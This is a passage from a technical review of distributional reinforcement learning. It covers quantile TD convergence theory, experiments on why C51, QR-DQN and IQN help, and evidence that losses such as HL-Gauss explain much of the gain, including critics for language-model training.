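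Dabney and colleagues analysed QR-DQN's design for a fixed policy, assuming that the agent keeps a table and knows the environment exactly. They proved that an exact Bellman update, followed by a reduction to N quantiles, multiplies the largest gap between corresponding quantiles in any two tables by at most γ. Repeating the operation therefore leads to one *fixed point*, a table of quantiles that the operation leaves unchanged.

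Learning from samples is harder to analyse, because each update depends on the direction of an estimate's error but not on its size. *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Rowland, Munos and colleagues, 2024) proved that the estimates still converge. The main idea is to track whichever estimate is furthest from its fixed-point value. Suppose it is too high by e. An exact update would lower it to within γe of that value, so sampled updates also lower it on average. The worst error therefore tends to shrink, and if the step sizes decline at a suitable rate, noise can't undo the progress. The rewards need a finite mean but not a finite variance, because no reward can move an estimate by more than the step size.

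Sometimes there are many fixed points. If the targets are 0 and 1 with equal probability, every number between them is a median, and the update doesn't favour any of them. The proof then guarantees convergence only to the set of fixed points, and in one small example the estimates kept moving within that set.

Even a unique fixed point can differ from the true return distribution. Each update keeps only N quantiles and the next update bootstraps from them, so the errors compound. Rowland and colleagues give an example with two states. The agent receives 2 at each step in the first state and −1 at each step in the second, it moves between them at random, and the discount is 0.9. The highest possible return is 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20, which would require staying in the first state forever, an event with probability 0. Yet with N = 2, the fixed point assigns half of the probability to a return of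 exactly 20.

For example, suppose the chance of staying in the first state is 0.6. The upper estimate there is the quantile at level 0.75. Its largest possible target is 2 plus 0.9 times the upper estimate, and this target has probability 0.6 × ½ = 0.3, so it covers the top 0.3 of the levels, including 0.75. The estimate therefore ends up equal to its own target, θ = 2 + 0.9θ, which gives θ = 20. All the other estimates bootstrap from it, directly or indirectly, so they are too high as well. With N = 100 the top estimate is still 20, but it has only a hundredth of the probability, and the rest of the distribution is very close to the truth.

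For rewards between R_min and R_max, the 1-Wasserstein distance between fixed point and truth is at most

(R_max − R_min) / (2N(1 − γ)²)

In the example, this bound is 150/N. At N = 2 it is 75, which is useless because the returns span only 30, but at N = 100 it is 1.5. The bound is much tighter when little is random. If everything is deterministic after the first k steps, it is multiplied by 1 − γᵏ, which is about 0.05 for k = 5 and γ = 0.99. Categorical methods don't improve in this way, because their projection keeps blurring the distribution even when nothing random happens. Rowland and colleagues therefore suggest that quantiles may be the better choice for nearly deterministic tasks.

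How fast the estimates approach the fixed point became clear only in 2026. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that with N quantiles, after T updates of every state, the largest error is of order √(N/T), ignoring logarithmic factors, if the step size falls in proportion to 1/T with a well-chosen constant. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many updates, and keeping the same accuracy with twice as many quantiles takes twice as many updates. With a constant step size η, the error stops falling at around √η. *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) had already found the same dependence on the number of quantiles and samples for a method that first builds a model of the environment from data and then solves for the fixed point. Learning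 in small steps therefore seems to waste few samples.

Choosing N is therefore a compromise, because with more quantiles the fixed point is closer to the true return distribution but takes longer to reach. Both 2026 results assume smoothly distributed rewards. All the guarantees for learning from samples apply only to agents that store their estimates in a table and follow a fixed policy, so they don't cover QR-DQN and IQN, which use neural networks and change their policy as they learn.

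### Continuous control, and dopamine

A game-playing agent can compare every joystick action and take the best, but a robot that sets the torque in each of its joints has infinitely many actions and can't compare them all. The usual solution is an *actor-critic* method, in which one network, the actor, outputs an action, and another, the critic, predicts the return. Training shifts the actor towards actions for which the critic predicts higher returns. This training uses only the mean of the critic's prediction, so a distributional critic can simply replace an ordinary one.

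D4PG did this in 2018 with a categorical critic like C51's, and Dabney and colleagues credit it with the best results at the time on various control tasks. Distributional soft actor-critic added return distributions to soft actor-critic, a method that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. Sony's racing agent for the game Gran Turismo, which beat leading human drivers, combined soft actor-critic with a quantile critic. Rowland and colleagues also list navigation of stratospheric balloons, robotic manipulation and the discovery of new algorithms among the uses of quantile learning.

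In 2020 neuroscientists and DeepMind researchers proposed asymmetric updates of this kind as a model of dopamine neurons. In this model, cells that react more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones learn optimistic predictions, and cells with the opposite bias learn pessimistic ones. In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that two classes of neurons in the striatum, a brain region that receives dopamine signals, mainly represent opposite tails of the reward distribution. A few months later, in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) reported that dopamine neurons in mice carry information about the distribution of the size and timing of future rewards.

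## Why should learning a distribution help? Tests from 2018 to 2023

C51, QR-DQN and IQN choose actions using only the mean return, so learning the rest of the distribution can't help them unless it changes how they learn the mean. The 2017 paper on C51 offered five possible explanations of how it helps, but the first thorough test showed that it gave no advantage in simple settings.

### When distributions change nothing

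*A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Castro and Bellemare, 2019) compares pairs of learners that start with the same mean returns and learn from the same experience. For each state and action, one learner keeps a mean return and the other keeps a distribution of returns. If their means agree after every update, both learners rank actions the same way, and the distributional learner's estimates of the mean are no less noisy.

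For agents that store their estimates in a table, distributional and ordinary learners have the same mean estimates. Suppose an action's estimated return is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, so its mean is 4. The target is the one from the earlier C51 example, with probability 0.4 at 0, 0.1 at 5 and 0.5 at 10, and a mean of 5.5. With a step size of 0.1, the distributional learner combines 90% of the old estimate with 10% of the target. That gives probabilities of 0.58 at 0, 0.01 at 5 and 0.41 at 10, with a mean of 4.15. The ordinary learner moves a tenth of the way from 4 to 5.5, which also gives 4.15. The two learners' means stay equal because the mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the means of its parts, and C51's projection preserves the mean.

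The proof requires a grid that covers every possible return. The proof also extends to a learner that follows the gradient of the squared Cramér distance, if the atoms are evenly spaced and the learner adjusts the cumulative probabilities. If it adjusts the individual probabilities instead, the means can differ. The result also holds for some linear models, which compute each cumulative probability as a weighted sum of fixed features of the state. In these models, the predicted probabilities must add up to 1, but some may be negative.

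With a nonlinear model, a single update can be enough to make a distributional learner's mean differ from an ordinary learner's. Suppose C51's softmax gives the returns 0, 5 and 10 probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the target probabilities are 0.35, 0 and 0.65. Both means are 6.5, so an ordinary learner would change nothing. C51 raises the logits θ for the two outer atoms and lowers the one for the middle atom, and with a step size of 0.1 its mean rises to 6.52. The shape of the target has affected the mean, though the mathematics gives no reason to expect the effect to help.

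In experiments by Lyle and colleagues, learning a distribution helped only when the agent also learned its own features. On a 12 × 12 grid world, the learner that adjusted cumulative probabilities performed identically to Q-learning when both used the same random seed. The one that adjusted individual probabilities did better than Q-learning on some seeds and worse on others. The researchers then built linear versions of DQN and C51 for two standard control problems, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum). They added S51, which learns a distribution without a softmax by minimising the squared Cramér distance. DQN learned fastest, especially on Acrobot, and handled having fewer features better than the others. In theory, one version of S51 should have matched DQN. The researchers attribute the mismatch to its initial predictions, which did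 not add up to 1.

When Lyle and colleagues replaced the fixed features with a small trained neural network, C51 generally did better than DQN, although both eventually reached the same score. S51 still did worse than C51, and much worse on Acrobot, so learning a distribution was not enough by itself, even with a neural network. They concluded that the benefit came mainly from better learning in the network's earlier layers and from the softmax.

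### Better features

The earlier layers of a network like DQN's turn the screen into a list of features, and the last layer computes each action's value as a weighted sum of them. C51's features have to support 51 weighted sums per action instead of one, so training may produce features that contain more information about the situation.

Those richer features could matter later, because the values keep changing as the policy improves. Dabney, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value-Improvement Path*, argue that deep agents overfit their features to the current values and are then badly prepared for the next ones. They gave a standard agent the extra task of predicting the series of value functions it passes through during training, which roughly doubled its mean and median scores on Atari. C51's median was also about twice DQN's, so extra predictions can evidently produce a gain of that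 size. But the extra predictions in this experiment were all means, so it supports the idea that additional predictions improve features without showing that this is why distributional agents do well.

Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, worked out how such predictions shape the features during training. An agent that has not yet found any reward can correctly predict a value of zero by shrinking the weights in its last layer, and once those weights are near zero, its features hardly change. If the network instead makes many predictions, each with its own fixed random weights, the features come to reflect which states lead to which others. The features still shrink towards zero if there is no reward, but predicting the values of randomly invented rewards prevents this.

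Adding more predictions does not always help. Lyle and Rowland found that, with very many outputs, predicting values under several discounts has the same effect on the features as predicting them under one average discount. The same is true of predicting values for several policies. Each task brings a separate benefit only if the tasks' weights start in independent directions. The theory also assumes that the last layer's weights never change. When the researchers let them change in a small grid world, the features developed differently.

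On Atari, a Double DQN agent that also predicted random rewards did well in games where real rewards are rare, including Montezuma's Revenge. It also improved in games with frequent rewards, which surprised the researchers, though it was unstable in Seaquest. This again shows a benefit from extra predictions unrelated to the spread of returns. There is still no general proof that extra predictions help an agent with its main task, which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as a limitation of the approach.

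### IQN with one sample

IQN allowed a more direct test, because its designer can choose how many quantile levels it samples in each update. In the IQN paper, Dabney and colleagues tried 1, 8, 32 and 64 levels for the estimates, and the same numbers for the targets, on six Atari games. They reasoned that if the benefit came from making many predictions at once, IQN with a single level for each should score about as well as DQN, because it too would have only one error to correct per update.

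The number of levels for the estimates did have a large effect early on, and scores over the first 10 million frames kept rising as the researchers added levels. Over this period, DQN averaged 32% of human performance and QR-DQN 144%. The number of levels for the targets also mattered early, which the researchers had not expected. Over the last 10 million of the 200 million frames, using 8 levels for the estimates and 8 for the targets gave most of the benefit.

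But with one level for each, IQN still scored about three times as much as DQN in the long run. Over the last 10 million frames, DQN averaged 253% and QR-DQN averaged 1,243%. So a large part of the gain remained even when IQN made only one prediction per update.

This result is weaker evidence against the feature-learning explanation than it looks. IQN draws a new quantile level for every update, so even with one sample at a time it must eventually learn the whole quantile function and features that support it. The experiment reduced the number of predictions per update but not their variety over training. IQN also kept its quantile loss and its extra layer for the level, neither of which DQN has. The result does show that an agent can get much of the long-run benefit without comparing many quantiles at once.

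### Quantiles as a way to estimate a mean

The 2019 equivalence covered only categorical methods. A quantile learner's mean can differ from an ordinary learner's even in a table, because its updates depend on the direction of an error, not its size. In *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation*, Rowland, Tang and colleagues (2023) asked whether this improves the estimate of the mean. Since a table has no features to learn, better features could not explain any improvement.

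Ordinary reinforcement learning changes its estimate of the mean return in proportion to the error, so one extreme reward can throw the estimate far off. A small step size limits the damage but slows learning. Quantile updates are limited in size, so a quantile learner can take larger steps and then average the quantiles to estimate the mean. Statisticians have long known that such averages can estimate a mean well when extreme values are common.

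The drawback is easiest to see when nothing is random. Suppose the true return is always 100, the estimate starts at 0 and the step size is 1. Ordinary learning reaches 100 in one update. A quantile learner's median moves by only 0.5 per update, so it needs 200 updates to reach 100, and then it keeps jumping between 100 and 100.5.

Quantile learning also has a bias that ordinary learning lacks, because reducing a distribution to quantiles can change its mean. Using enough quantiles makes this bias arbitrarily small, even when rewards are unbounded, as long as their mean is finite. This may take more quantiles when extreme rewards are more common.

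Rowland and colleagues compared quantile learning with ordinary learning on nine small problems, which combined three kinds of movement between states (a fixed cycle, a few possible next states, or many) with three kinds of reward (fixed, bell-shaped noise, or noise with occasional large values). They ran each method 1,000 times at each of many step sizes and measured its squared error after 1,000 updates. With 128 quantiles and the best step size for each method, quantile learning was more accurate wherever movement was random, even with fixed rewards, and wherever the reward noise had occasional large values. Ordinary learning was far better on the fixed cycle with fixed rewards. As they added noise to the rewards on this cycle, quantile learning steadily improved relative to ordinary learning.

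Quantile learning had a large advantage when rewards were so extreme that their variance was infinite. Learning 16 quantiles worked about as well as learning 128, but learning only one did worse than ordinary learning on several problems.

A further experiment tested whether the benefit came only from the limited size of the updates. The researchers kept the quantile update but built each target from the mean of the next state's estimates, so the learner's quantiles described the randomness of one step rather than of the whole return. This version was generally less accurate than true quantile learning and, on several random problems, less accurate than ordinary learning. On the cycle with bell-shaped noise, neither quantile version has any bias, so the difference must have come from noisier updates. Near the final answer, the altered version's updates often had several times the variance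 of those in true quantile learning.

Learning the full distribution helped here in a way that the quantile loss alone did not, because true quantile learning compares each estimate with many targets. If half of the targets are above the median estimate and half below, their pushes cancel and the estimate doesn't move. With only one target, it has to move up or down every time.

It is hard to explain the Atari results this way, though, because the games are nearly deterministic, and quantile learning did worst in tabular problems of that kind. A deep agent might still face the apparent randomness that the C51 paper described, but these experiments used a fixed policy and no network, so they did not test this. They also cannot explain C51's results, since the 2019 result means that a tabular categorical learner would usually have had no advantage.

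### Small costs and faster learning

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, looked for a guarantee that a distributional agent needs less experience. They describe tasks by costs instead of rewards, scaled so that the total for an episode is between 0 and 1. An agent's *regret* is the extra cost that it pays while learning, compared with always following the best policy. If K is the number of episodes and V* is the lowest achievable mean cost, then, ignoring constants and other factors, the usual guarantee and the new one are

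usual: √K

small-loss: √(K × V*) + log K

With 10,000 episodes and V* = 0.01, the first is 100 and the second is about 19. If V* is 1, the second gives no advantage. These numbers illustrate only the trend. The constants in the full theorem are as large as 18,000, and at 10,000 episodes its bound is larger than the highest possible regret.

The intuition is that when costs can't be negative, a mean near 0 leaves little room for variation. Almost all of the probability has to be near 0. An agent that fits distributions by *maximum likelihood*, meaning that it prefers the distribution that makes the observed costs most probable, can exploit this. The proof measures the difference between two distributions f and g by

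D(f, g) = ∫ (f(y) − g(y))² / (f(y) + g(y)) dy

and shows that their means satisfy

|mean of f − mean of g| ≤ √((mean of f + mean of g) × D(f, g))

Maximum likelihood keeps D small, and if the two means are also small, the bound implies that they are even closer together. Suppose the cost is either 0 or 1. If the probability of a cost of 1 is 0.01 under one model and 0.02 under another, D is about 0.0034. If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.51, D is only 0.0002. The means differ by 0.01 in both cases, so the squared error is the same, but D is about 17 times as large for the gap near 0, which makes that gap easier to detect with likelihood.

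For tasks with many steps, the theorem also requires *distributional Bellman completeness*, which means that if the agent's family of models contains a distribution for the next step, it also contains the exact result of a Bellman update on that distribution. The algorithm explores by keeping every model that fits the data well and acting on the most optimistic one, which is computationally intractable to find in general. With simple random exploration, stored experience and a grid of returns, the algorithm becomes essentially C51, but the theorem does not cover that version.

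Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for learning from a fixed set of past data. The agent can do nearly as well as a given policy if the data cover that policy well or if the policy's cost is very low, whereas ordinary guarantees depend on coverage alone.

The result is a weak explanation of why distributions help, because an agent can get this kind of guarantee by changing its training loss, without learning a distribution, at least in one-step tasks (contextual bandits). An earlier algorithm for these tasks, FastCB, has a small-loss guarantee that depends in the same way on the number of actions and the lowest achievable cost. FastCB predicts only the mean, and it trains that prediction with a form of cross-entropy.

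Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that their distributional algorithm had lower costs than FastCB on three tasks built from real data: setting house prices, rating the risk of insurance customers and classifying images. It also did better than an algorithm trained with squared error. Their theory explains the advantage over squared error but, as they acknowledge, does not fully explain the advantage over FastCB.

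### When the advantage appears

Later work has found that the benefit depends on the task. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapted distributional methods to agents that maximise their average reward per step, with no discounting. The new algorithms were competitive with their non-distributional counterparts, whereas on Atari distributional methods had brought large gains.

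*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) studied systems in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If the gap between two nearby states doubles at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the difference in discounted reward after ten steps could be over 900 times the initial one. This makes a single sampled return a very erratic training target. But the probabilities of different outcomes may change only gradually from one state to the next, just as a climate can be stable while its weather is unpredictable.

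Their theorem bounds the 1-Wasserstein distance between the return distributions at two states s₁ and s₂ by

K_R / (1 − γK_P) × (distance between s₁ and s₂)

K_R limits how quickly the reward changes with the state, and K_P limits how quickly the distribution of next states changes. The bound requires γK_P to be less than 1, which isn't true of a fully observed deterministic chaotic system. The researchers argue that noise usually makes this condition hold in practice, but adding zero-mean noise to the next state doesn't reduce K_P, because the average next states stay as far apart as before.

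The researchers themselves point out another difficulty. The difference between two means is never larger than the Wasserstein distance between their distributions, so the mean return is also smooth under the same conditions. They therefore attribute the advantage to the training loss, expecting steadier updates when it compares distributions.

One study tested DQN and QR-DQN on four tasks with six random seeds each. In two of the tasks, the agent tries to hold a chaotic system at a fixed point. One of these systems is the logistic map, where the state x becomes (3.8 + a)x(1 − x) and the agent chooses a small adjustment a. In the other two tasks, a weak swimmer must use chaotic currents to reach a goal. QR-DQN's one-step errors varied more smoothly across states than DQN's on the logistic map, and its gradients stayed within a narrower range.

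QR-DQN scored only marginally or inconsistently better than DQN on the two stabilisation tasks. Rudd-Jones and colleagues suggest that successful control removes the chaos and narrows the range of returns, so learning the distribution adds little. QR-DQN had a clearer advantage in the currents, where the chaos persists, although its early training in one of them was unstable.

PPO, a standard method that adjusts the policy directly and does not learn a return distribution, needed about a fifth of the training time on all four tasks. It also scored highest on every task except the logistic map. Its policy changes smoothly with the state, while DQN and QR-DQN switch actions abruptly whenever another action's estimate becomes the highest. Learning a return distribution may therefore have helped these agents with a problem that PPO largely avoids. QR-DQN also uses a different loss from DQN, so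 comparing the two cannot establish whether the distribution itself was responsible.

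## Is it the distribution or the loss function? Evidence from 2024 to 2026

By switching from squared error to cross-entropy, C51 in effect turned regression (predicting a number) into classification (assigning probabilities to a fixed set of classes). That change alone may explain its scores, though in 2017 Bellemare and colleagues listed the loss last among their five possible explanations. Testing this requires an agent that keeps the classification but doesn't learn the return distribution.

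### A histogram around a single number

Ehsan Imani and Martha White proposed the *histogram loss* for ordinary regression in 2018. It converts each target number into a histogram, which the network learns to predict. In the version called HL-Gauss, the histogram follows a bell curve. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues applied HL-Gauss to reinforcement learning in *Stop Regressing* (2024).

1. The agent computes the ordinary Q-learning target, y.
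2. It centres a bell curve with standard deviation σ on y.
3. It gives each bin the area of the curve above that bin. For a bin of width w centred on zᵢ, this is mᵢ = Φ((zᵢ + w/2 − y)/σ) − Φ((zᵢ − w/2 − y)/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.
4. It moves the network's predicted probabilities pᵢ towards mᵢ with the same cross-entropy loss as C51.
5. Whenever it needs a value, either to act or to compute the next target, it takes the mean, Σ zᵢpᵢ.

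Suppose the bins are 1 wide and centred on the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the target is 5.5. Farebrother and colleagues usually set σ to 0.75 of a bin. The bins at 5 and 6 then each get a probability of 0.41, those at 4 and 7 get 0.09, and those at 3 and 8 get 0.004, which gives a mean of 5.5.

C51 would build a very different target from the same experience. In the earlier example, where the next state's return is 0 or 10, C51 puts half of the probability at 1 and half at 10. HL-Gauss first reduces the next state's return to its mean of 5, then puts a single hump around 5.5, a return that never occurs. The hump has the same width whether the future is certain or random. HL-Gauss can capture the randomness of one step, because different rewards put the hump in different places, but it averages away all later randomness. Its output therefore contains almost no information about risk,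 even though it looks like a return distribution.

Two simpler targets serve as controls. A *one-hot* target puts all of the probability in the bin nearest to y. A *two-hot* target splits it between the two nearest bins so that the mean equals y. This is C51's projection applied to a single number. DeepMind's game-playing agent MuZero had already used two-hot targets.

### The result that changed the argument

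Farebrother and colleagues first changed only the loss in DQN. They trained each version for 200 million frames on 60 Atari games, with a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the agent's previous action. Every version used the Adam optimiser, which removed one of the confounding differences in the 2017 comparison. HL-Gauss scored highest, followed by C51, squared error and two-hot. The HL-Gauss agent did not learn a return distribution, and the researchers concluded that C51's loss was perhaps more important than its distribution.

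HL-Gauss also beat C51 when agents learned from a fixed set of stored experience on 17 games. Agents trained with squared error got worse if training went on too long, while those trained with HL-Gauss or C51 generally did not.

The larger gains came with larger networks, which value learning had previously struggled to use.

| Task | Network | HL-Gauss compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Atari games, one agent per game | Up to 8 copies of one layer ("experts") | Squared error | About 30% |
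| Many Atari games or variants at once | ResNet-101 | Squared error | 1.8 to 2.1 times the score |
| 40 Atari games at once, from stored data | ResNet-101, 80 million parameters | Best earlier result, from C51 | About 45% |
| Wordle, from stored games | Transformer, 125 million parameters | Squared error | 40% |
| Simulated robot arm lifting 17 kitchen objects | Transformer, 60 million parameters | Squared error | 67% at the peak |

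On 63 variants of the game Asteroids, agents with squared error got much worse as the network grew, while those with HL-Gauss improved slightly. The third row is the most relevant to C51 because the researchers replaced only the distributional target and kept the rest of the earlier C51 recipe. They also trained networks to copy the move values of the chess engine Stockfish, and HL-Gauss solved more puzzles than one-hot targets did. That experiment used neither bootstrapping nor squared error, so it is evidence for smoothing the targets but not for choosing classification over regression.

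### Where the gain comes from

A softmax over bins also confines values to a fixed range, which might stabilize training by itself. Farebrother and colleagues tested this by keeping the softmax but training its mean with squared error. This gave no improvement, so the output format alone could not explain the gain seen with cross-entropy.

Smoothing also helped, and a wide range of σ values beat two-hot on 13 games. The best σ stayed about the same when the number of bins changed, which suggests that the benefit comes from treating returns within a certain distance of each other as similar, however many bins that distance covers.

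Other experiments tested when cross-entropy helps. When the researchers added random noise to the rewards in stored data, HL-Gauss lost less performance than squared error. Most of its advantage disappeared when agents only estimated the value of the fixed policy that had collected the data, instead of looking for a better one. Cross-entropy therefore seems to help partly because the targets keep moving as the policy improves. HL-Gauss also produced better features. With the rest of the network frozen, a new last layer learned to play better on its features than on those from the other losses. In 2019, Lyle and colleagues had traced C51's benefit largely to its features, and this experiment shows that an agent can get better features without learning a return distribution.

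With the random repeats switched off, HL-Gauss and squared error did about equally well, and both beat C51. (A figure caption in the paper describes HL-Gauss as winning only in this deterministic case, apparently by mistake.) This fits poorly with the 2017 results, in which C51 beat DQN in games without such repeats. Some of C51's lead may therefore have come from Adam, which earlier work had found to narrow the gap between distributional and ordinary agents.

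The ranking on the 60 games also contains evidence that the distribution matters. C51 scored higher than two-hot, and the only difference between them is that C51 passes back the whole distribution from the next state, while two-hot passes back just its mean. Farebrother and colleagues attribute two-hot's weakness to spreading too little probability to nearby bins. On that view, C51's return distribution was useful mainly as a source of smoothing, and a bell curve is a better one. This is plausible, but they did not test a version of C51 with the same smoothing as HL-Gauss. They showed that an agent can do without the distribution, but not whether the distribution adds anything once the loss and the smoothing are right.

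Cross-entropy also cannot explain why QR-DQN and IQN score far above DQN, because they use a quantile loss. Both losses limit how much a single surprising target can change the network, so steadier updates might explain the gains of agents trained with either loss.

### Gradients and the cost of bins

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the output θᵢ is pᵢ − mᵢ, which always lies between −1 and 1. The gradient of squared error, by contrast, grows in proportion to the error, so an error of 100 produces a gradient 100 times as large as an error of 1.

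*XQC* (2025) examined the curvature of the critic's loss. The *condition number* is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest, and when it is large, a step small enough for the steep directions makes hardly any progress in the flat ones. Combining cross-entropy with normalisation of the network's activations and weights gave condition numbers orders of magnitude smaller than the baselines'. The resulting agent was competitive with the best methods on 55 continuous-control tasks with one set of settings. The analysis helps to explain why cross-entropy trains well, but it doesn't show what the distribution contributes, because the cross-entropy loss is itself distributional.

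Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues (2025) also used the non-distributional version, HL-Gauss, to train simulated robots from only fresh experience in *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization*. Their agent did worse without HL-Gauss, whether each round of training used 131,072 steps of experience or 32,768. Removing the limit on how fast the policy may change hurt performance even more. The researchers expected that C51 could easily work as well.

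Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the loss can matter even when the agent learns no features. The cost of acting on imperfect values is at most the sum of two average absolute errors, one for the best actions and one for the chosen actions. Squared error is a looser guide, because it gives too much weight to large errors in rare situations. Their alternative, for outcomes between 0 and 1, is the *log-loss*:

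loss = −y log x − (1 − y) log(1 − x)

where x is the prediction and y the outcome. This is cross-entropy with two classes, and on average it is lowest when x is the mean outcome.

An example adapted from their proof shows the difference. A common situation arises 99% of the time and always pays 0.995. A rare one arises 1% of the time and pays 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner has 100 observations and must choose between the true model, which predicts 0.995 for the common situation and 0.5 for the rare one, and a false model, which predicts about 0.962 and 0. Suppose the rare situation turns up once and pays 0, as happens in nearly one dataset in five. The true model's squared error is 0.25 and the false model's is 99 × 0.033² = 0.11, so a learner using squared error picks the false model, even though it is wrong about the common situation. Under the log-loss, the false model's loss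 is 0.69 lower on the rare observation but about 2.35 higher across the other 99, so the learner picks the true model.

The advantage, much like the small-loss guarantee of Wang and colleagues (2023), depends on the best policy earning close to the maximum. Ayoub and colleagues tested it on a pendulum-balancing task, using a linear model with fixed features. With the smaller of two feature sets, log-loss and a categorical loss led to fewer falls than squared error. With the larger set, all three did about equally well, though log-loss learned fastest. This is only one task, but it qualifies the 2019 finding that cross-entropy helps only with a deep network. The log-loss agent predicted a single number rather than a return distribution.

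The same researchers point out that a classification learner loses a target's position within its bin if it records only which bin the target falls in. With bins 1 wide, repeated targets of 5.3 would all train the bin at 5, and more data would not correct the error. Ayoub and colleagues remove this bias by multiplying the bin indicator by y inside the loss, so that the minimum recovers the exact mean. Two-hot targets avoid the problem by construction, and HL-Gauss nearly avoids it except near the ends of the grid. In the earlier grid from 0 to 10, a quarter of the bell curve for a target of 10 falls off the end, and the rest has a mean of about 9.6.

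The designer therefore has to guess the range of returns, just as with C51. Chang, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning*, made the range learnable. They start from a bound on the squared error of the value:

squared error ≤ 4M² × KL + 2 × (truncation bias)²

M is the larger absolute value of the range's two endpoints, KL is the amount by which the cross-entropy exceeds its minimum, and the truncation bias is the shift caused by cutting off the bell curve. A narrower range reduces the first term but increases the truncation bias. A range that suits a poor early policy may not suit a better later one, so no fixed range is best throughout training. The paper's algorithm, DySEL, shrinks the range while penalising any probability that falls outside it. It matched HL-Gauss with a fixed range on most continuous-control tasks and did better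 on several, most clearly those with humanoid bodies.

### The test on language-model critics

When reinforcement learning trains a language model to solve mathematics problems, the state is the text so far, each action adds a word or part of one (a *token*), and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. PPO uses a critic to predict the expected return, which without discounting is the probability of eventual success. It then adjusts the policy using the *advantage*, which is the outcome minus this prediction. If the true probability is 0.1 but the critic predicts 0.6, a success gets a boost of 0.4 instead of 0.9, and a failure gets a penalty of 0.6 instead of 0.1.

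In August 2026, *Start Classifying* (2026) replaced the squared-error critic in this setting with HL-Gauss and left the rest of PPO unchanged. For its main experiment, it trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tested it on five sets of competition problems with 256 attempts at each problem. Average accuracy counts all attempts, while pass@256 is the share of problems that the model solved at least once.

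| Critic | Outputs | Average accuracy | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| Two bins, success or failure | 2 | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| One-hot | 101 | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| Two-hot | 101 | 17.55 | 45.00 |
| HL-Gauss | 101 | 18.74 | 48.06 |

DAPO, a rival method that has no critic and compares several answers to the same problem, scored 16.00 and 42.34.

The one-hot critic has as many outputs as HL-Gauss but a lower average accuracy than squared error, so a larger output layer is not enough. The two-bin critic has only two outputs and still gains seven points on pass@256, which suggests that classification by itself helps preserve the model's ability to solve problems it rarely gets right. Rare successes affect pass@256 far more than average accuracy. Raising the chance of solving a problem from 0.1% to 0.3% adds only 0.2 points to average accuracy on that problem, but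 raises the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts from 23% to 54%. Smoothing accounts for the rest of HL-Gauss's lead, adding 1.2 points of average accuracy and 3.1 of pass@256 over two-hot.

The amount of smoothing matters more here than it did on Atari. Widening the bell curve from 0.75 of a bin to one bin lowered average accuracy to 17.00, below that of two-hot, and widening it to two bins lowered accuracy to 16.48.

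Some of these differences may be due to chance. Under the published settings, the critic's target is the final outcome, 0 or 1, and two-hot puts about 92% of the probability in the bin where one-hot puts all of it. The two targets are almost identical, yet the resulting models differ by 2.7 points of average accuracy, nearly as much as the headline gain of 2.9. HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error is more credible because it also appeared with the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base model (17.18 against 15.33), on mathematics with a code tool (39.15 against 37.45), and on seven sets of questions that required searching for information (47.13 against 44.91).

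The researchers also measured the critics' accuracy directly. They had the model continue each of 7,680 partial solutions 256 times to estimate its true chance of success, then compared that estimate with the critics' predictions. HL-Gauss reduced the Brier score, a squared error for probabilities, by 19%. The gap was widest for partial solutions that were more likely to fail than succeed, where HL-Gauss scored 0.121 and squared error 0.296. The squared-error critic was too optimistic about these, which weakens the training signal from rare successes.

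By the end of training, the squared-error critic's average penalty for failure on one exam was 2.6 times its average boost for success, whereas the two were about equal for HL-Gauss. For a perfectly calibrated critic, this ratio equals the odds of success, so 2.6 would be correct if 72% of the sampled steps belonged to successful answers, and a ratio of 1 would be correct only if half did. *Start Classifying* does not treat the imbalance as a proven cause of the lower scores, and the Brier scores are better evidence.

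This experiment tests the loss well but reveals little about the value of learning a distribution, because the mean of a return that is always 0 or 1 determines its whole distribution. The two-bin critic therefore already learns the full return distribution, yet its average accuracy is slightly lower than that of squared error. The HL-Gauss critic learns a blurred version of much the same distribution. Since its targets are real outcomes, its histogram develops one hump near 0 and another near 1, weighted by the chances of failure and success. The critics differ in how well they train, but none could have learned more about the return than the others.

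### Language-model critics that keep the distribution

Other researchers train language models with critics that explicitly model the return distribution. In *DVPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) studied training with unreliable rewards. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics and science questions whose "correct" answers came from a majority vote among five of the model's own attempts, so some were wrong. Their critic predicts 200 quantiles of the return at each token and averages three separate sets of predictions. Extra losses pull in the lower tail, on the theory that very bad outcomes are often noise, and stretch the upper tail to encourage exploration. The policy update uses only the mean of the predicted distribution.

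After training on science questions, DVPO averaged 39.63% over seven test sets, compared with 37.34% for PPO. After training on mathematics, it averaged 39.70%, compared with PPO's 34.72%. In dialogue, it reached 86.79%, slightly above PPO's 85.20% and the untrained model's 86.26%.

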